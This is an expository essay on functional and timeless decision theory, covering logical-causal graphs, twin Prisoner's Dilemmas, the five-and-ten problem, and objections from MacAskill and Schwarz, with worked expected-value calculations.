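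The error would cost the agent money if it could bet on its twin's act while choosing its own. With p at 0.5, it would pay up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the twin cooperates, then defect and lose what it paid. Yudkowsky describes a similar bet in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can answer that the agent should first work out that it will defect and lower p to 0, as in deliberation to an equilibrium. This corrects the forecast, but the agent still gets a payoff of 1.

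### A node for the program's output

Yudkowsky argues that the physical graph is wrong even as a description of what the agent believes. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both but haven't done the multiplication. Someone you trust says the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you think these are equally likely.

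If the two displays had only physical common causes, the causal Markov condition would make them independent once you knew the calculators' physical states. There would be a 0.25 chance that Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168, so a ticket paying $100 in that case would be worth $25. But you wouldn't pay 10 cents for it, because you know the calculators will agree.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about what your own beliefs imply, not a physical cause acting on the machines. Someone who could see every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need it.

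The physical graph of the twins has the same fault. An agent that has read the shared code, but hasn't worked out what it does, is unsure about both acts and certain that they match. A logical-causal model represents this with a node F for the program's output:

A ← F → O

A → U ← O

An intervention on F changes what the program outputs everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with changing how the source code compiles on one machine, which would not affect the twin. Under do(F = C) both players cooperate and the agent gets 2, while under do(F = D) both defect and it gets 1.

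The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein add a random variable, X, with an arrow into O. It determines whether the opponent does the same as the agent or the opposite. If they match 90% of the time, the values are

Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defect: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

If the players match 80% of the time, the expected payoff is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Cooperating is better if they match more than 3/4 of the time, which is also the threshold for EDT.

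Intervening on F differs from the earlier mistake of intervening on the common cause T. F is the result of the agent's current deliberation, and setting F also fixes A, which setting T did not.

But adding the node doesn't by itself justify cooperating. Yudkowsky stresses that people can use his diagrams to make predictions without accepting his decision theory. A causal theorist can draw F, intervene on A by cutting the arrow from F to A, and defect. The remaining disagreement is about which node an agent sets by choosing.

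### From timeless to functional decision theory

Douglas Hofstadter had already suggested superrationality, in which players take into account that others who reason as they do will probably reach the same answer. Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a way to formalise this. The agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation and picks the output that would lead to the best results if it occurred everywhere the computation runs.

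The online post *Decision theory* compares three places to intervene: the agent's act, the physical circuitry that produces the act, and the output of the computation. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has scanned the circuitry, intervening there is enough to favour one-boxing. But a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma hasn't scanned the agent, so changing the agent's circuitry doesn't affect the twin's act. Only intervening on the output favours cooperating, because the twin runs the same computation.

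Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, states the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph of causal and logical influences, x is what it has observed, and V is utility. On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the agent's graph that represents the output of this same calculation. This self-reference is harmless because a program can contain a description of itself without containing its output. When the agent observes something new, it intervenes on the FDT node for that observation instead of conditioning on what it saw, which makes the theory updateless.

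Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, they "subjunctively depend" on it. The systems need no shared history. If aliens had independently invented arithmetic, their calculators would still agree with ours. But if two calculators both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other in this sense. FDT keeps only the correlations that come from a shared function or from causal influence, so it recommends smoking in the lesion case, because the tumour isn't computing anything about the agent.

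FDT also has its own version of dominance. If the agent holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on F, cooperating with a twin is better than defecting. CDT holds different things fixed, so dominance can't settle the argument between the two theories.

Intervening on F can also select an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two copies of one program each get 3 if it outputs "stag" and 2 if it outputs "hare", so FDT recommends the stag without needing p. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a larger case in which each of ten agents can pay $1,000 to vote and gets $1,000,000 if all ten do. CDT recommends voting only if the chance that the other nine all vote is above 0.001. If those nine vote independently with equal probability, each one's probability of voting must be above about 0.46. Ten agents who know that they all follow FDT will vote, and each gains $999,000.

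### When two programs count as the same

The arrows from F are easy to place when the programs are exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if it were written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. No general test exists. A commenter on *Decision theory* objects that it can be impossible to determine whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs.

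Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", from a computation, which is an algorithm together with its inputs. Only a computation has a fixed output. Strictly speaking, two copies of a program in rooms with different coloured walls run different computations, so they are not guaranteed to act alike. Yudkowsky expects them to act alike if the wall colour is irrelevant to the choice. The graph therefore depends on the modeller's judgement about which details are irrelevant.

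William MacAskill argued in 2019 that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same abroad as here, the two calculators compute different functions, but if its meaning is reversed, they compute the same function and write the answers differently. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is right. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs at least determine which outputs count as cooperating, but they don't determine how similar the reasoning behind those outputs has to be for two players to count as running the same program.

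The answer can change the recommendation even if the players match equally often. Suppose the opponent is a copy with probability c and otherwise an unrelated player who cooperates with probability r. Then

EU(do(F = C)) = 2c + 2r(1 − c)

EU(do(F = D)) = c + (1 + 2r)(1 − c)

and cooperating is better by 2c − 1. With r = 1/2 and c = 0.8, the players match 90% of the time, and FDT recommends cooperating by a margin of 0.6. If they match 90% of the time only because they had a similar upbringing, c is 0 and FDT recommends defecting by a margin of 1. Most pairs of people are probably somewhere between these cases. They have learned some of the same arguments but don't run the same program.

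MacAskill makes a related objection about Newcomb's problem. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases its predictions on this. The predictor isn't running the agent's decision procedure, so FDT recommends two-boxing, even though the predictor may be as accurate as one that simulates the agent. MacAskill also finds it implausible that the right choice should change abruptly when a process becomes sophisticated enough to count as computing the agent's decision.

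Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the dependence weakens gradually as a predictor's model of the agent gets worse. This would avoid an abrupt change, but they give no way to measure the dependence. Yudkowsky himself draws an arrow from the agent's computation to an imperfect prediction of it, a method he calls "somewhat ad-hoc". He suspects that graphs of this kind are the wrong tool, because knowing the first statement in a chain of proofs settles all the others, whereas knowing the first event in a causal chain usually leaves the later ones uncertain.

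### Learning what depends on what

Nobody knows how a modeller who can't read the programs could learn the logical arrows from experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Records of past games are not enough to tell copies from people with the same temperament, because both can match equally often. An experimenter could force one machine to cooperate, but this intervention on A would leave the twin unaffected. Installing a new program on both machines would change both acts, but they would then compute a different function. The formula concerns what would happen if the same function had a different output, which no experimenter can bring about.

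Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision procedure. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the twin runs the agent's actual procedure. The agent would have to imagine the twin switching too, so it would again need to know which other systems change when it does.

### The five-and-ten problem

Even if the agent knows exactly which program it is, it is unclear what it means to suppose that the program outputs something else. An ordinary intervention deletes one equation and keeps the rest, so the altered model contains no contradiction. But a fixed program's output follows from the program itself, so someone who supposes a different output has to decide which other truths of logic and arithmetic to give up.

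One option is to let the agent reason with ordinary "if" statements. The five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant helped to popularise in 2018, shows how this can fail. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code, looks for a proof of what it would get by taking each note, and takes the one with the higher proven payoff. Suppose the first proof it finds is of this statement:

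S: if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0.

The agent then takes the $5 and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever the part after "if" is false. The proof was therefore correct, although the agent could have had $10.

The argument just given shows that if the agent finds a proof of S first, S is true. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So an agent that can follow this argument about itself may find a proof of S, even though S might seem too strange to prove. Whether it does depends on how it searches, because it could first find a proof that taking the $10 yields 10.

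Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based agent that avoids the trap by first looking for an act that provably yields the best payoff, 10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 yields 10, it would take the $5 and get 5, so the proof would be wrong. No such proof exists as long as the agent's mathematics proves only true statements. The agent therefore finds the ordinary proof that taking the $10 yields 10, and takes the $10.

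The same method can still give bad advice about other programs. Suppose a program always outputs "low", which pays 1, when "medium" would pay 2 and "high" would pay 3. One can prove that the program doesn't output "medium", and therefore that if it outputs "medium", it gets 3. The method may then identify "medium" as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein question whether it makes any more sense to ask what such a program could have done than to ask the same of a rock with "low" written on it.

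Their method has other limits. It requires deciding whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. It also works only if the outcome is provable, so it can't handle a copy that matches the agent only 90% of the time. Finally, it can put an agent at a disadvantage for predicting well. In one game, two players each write a number from 0 to 10 and are paid what they wrote if the total is at most 10. A human who has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

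Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same difficulty, because a deterministic agent that follows CDT also imagines itself doing something it can't do. They argue that if imagining control over a function's output is a delusion, so is imagining control over one's act. This fairly answers the charge that FDT is uniquely strange. But CDT has a rule for what to hold fixed when the act changes, and a modeller can often learn the graph that the rule needs. FDT uses the same rule without a comparable way to obtain the graph.

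### Objections from MacAskill and Schwarz

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill anyone who takes that box, while the right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right one. She left a note in which she wrote that she expected the agent to take the right box. She made only one error in a trillion trillion predictions.

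FDT recommends taking the left box. If the program outputs "left" on seeing the bomb, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the bomb out, so the agent saves $100. On these figures, paying for the right box would be better only if the agent valued its life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks the recommendation is plainly wrong, because the agent can see the bomb and knows that taking the left box will kill it. Defenders of FDT answer that agents with this program almost never face the bomb, and that the same reasoning makes them rich in Transparent Newcomb.

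Schwarz raised a similar objection in 2018. A man is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make his own life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child. A defender can reply that the case is unfair to FDT, because a son who followed CDT would not share a decision procedure with his father and so would not face the same problem.

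Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on which theory it follows. They admit they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. FDT agents can never avoid the punishment, but agents that follow other theories can, even though it depends only on behaviour.

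In both Bomb and Schwarz's case, FDT ignores something the agent already knows, either that the bomb is there or that the agent exists. The objections therefore count more against failing to condition on observations than against the logical node. The updateful version of FDT keeps the node but conditions on observations. Its followers would take the right box in Bomb and decline to have the child in Schwarz's case. They would still cooperate with a twin, because the twins observe nothing before they choose, but they would miss out on the million in Transparent Newcomb.

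Schwarz also suggests that a designer who wants a successful agent could build one that follows CDT and cares about others. An agent that cared enough about its opponent would cooperate with a twin, but only because its payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. It would also cooperate with a program that always defects, and would get nothing for itself. An FDT agent would defect against that program, because the program's output doesn't depend on the agent's.

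### Cooperating by conditioning alone

EDT recommends cooperating with a twin even if the graph has no logical nodes. The twins' acts always match, so P(O = C | A = C) is 1 and P(O = C | A = D) is 0, and the expected values of cooperating and defecting are again 2 and 1.

But conditioning works only if the agent is unsure what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent that can take $1 or $100 and is almost certain to take the $1. It would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disrupted its circuits, and it would then have to pay $1,000 for a check-up. For this agent, taking the $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray, so EDT values it at about −$900. EDT therefore recommends the $1, and the agent takes it, as it expected to.

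The same thing can happen with a twin. Suppose each copy independently does the opposite of what the program outputs 1% of the time, and the agent gives only a 0.001 chance that the program outputs "cooperate". If the agent cooperates, the most likely explanation is an error in its own machine, which is no evidence about the twin. The twin then has only about a 0.10 chance of cooperating, compared with about 0.01 if the agent defects. Under EDT, cooperating is worth about 0.20 and defecting about 1.02, so EDT recommends defecting against a nearly perfect copy. Intervening on F gives 1.99 for cooperating and 1.01 for defecting, whatever the agent expected to do.

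A defender of EDT can say that an agent so sure of its act has stopped deliberating. This reply doesn't help in Evidential Blackmail, where even an agent that knows itself well will pay $100 million if it follows EDT. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but for different reasons. A CDT agent that has refused thinks that if it had paid, the message would still have come and it would have lost another $100 million. An FDT agent that has refused thinks that if its program had output "pay", the researcher would have predicted this and, since there was a scandal, would not have sent the message, though the scandal would still have happened.

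Updateless EDT avoids paying, but it can't distinguish a shared program from a shared upbringing if both produce the same correlation. In the worked Prisoner's Dilemma, it recommends cooperating even if T is only a shared upbringing. FDT recommends defecting in that case, provided the modeller is right that the players' reasoning has nothing in common.
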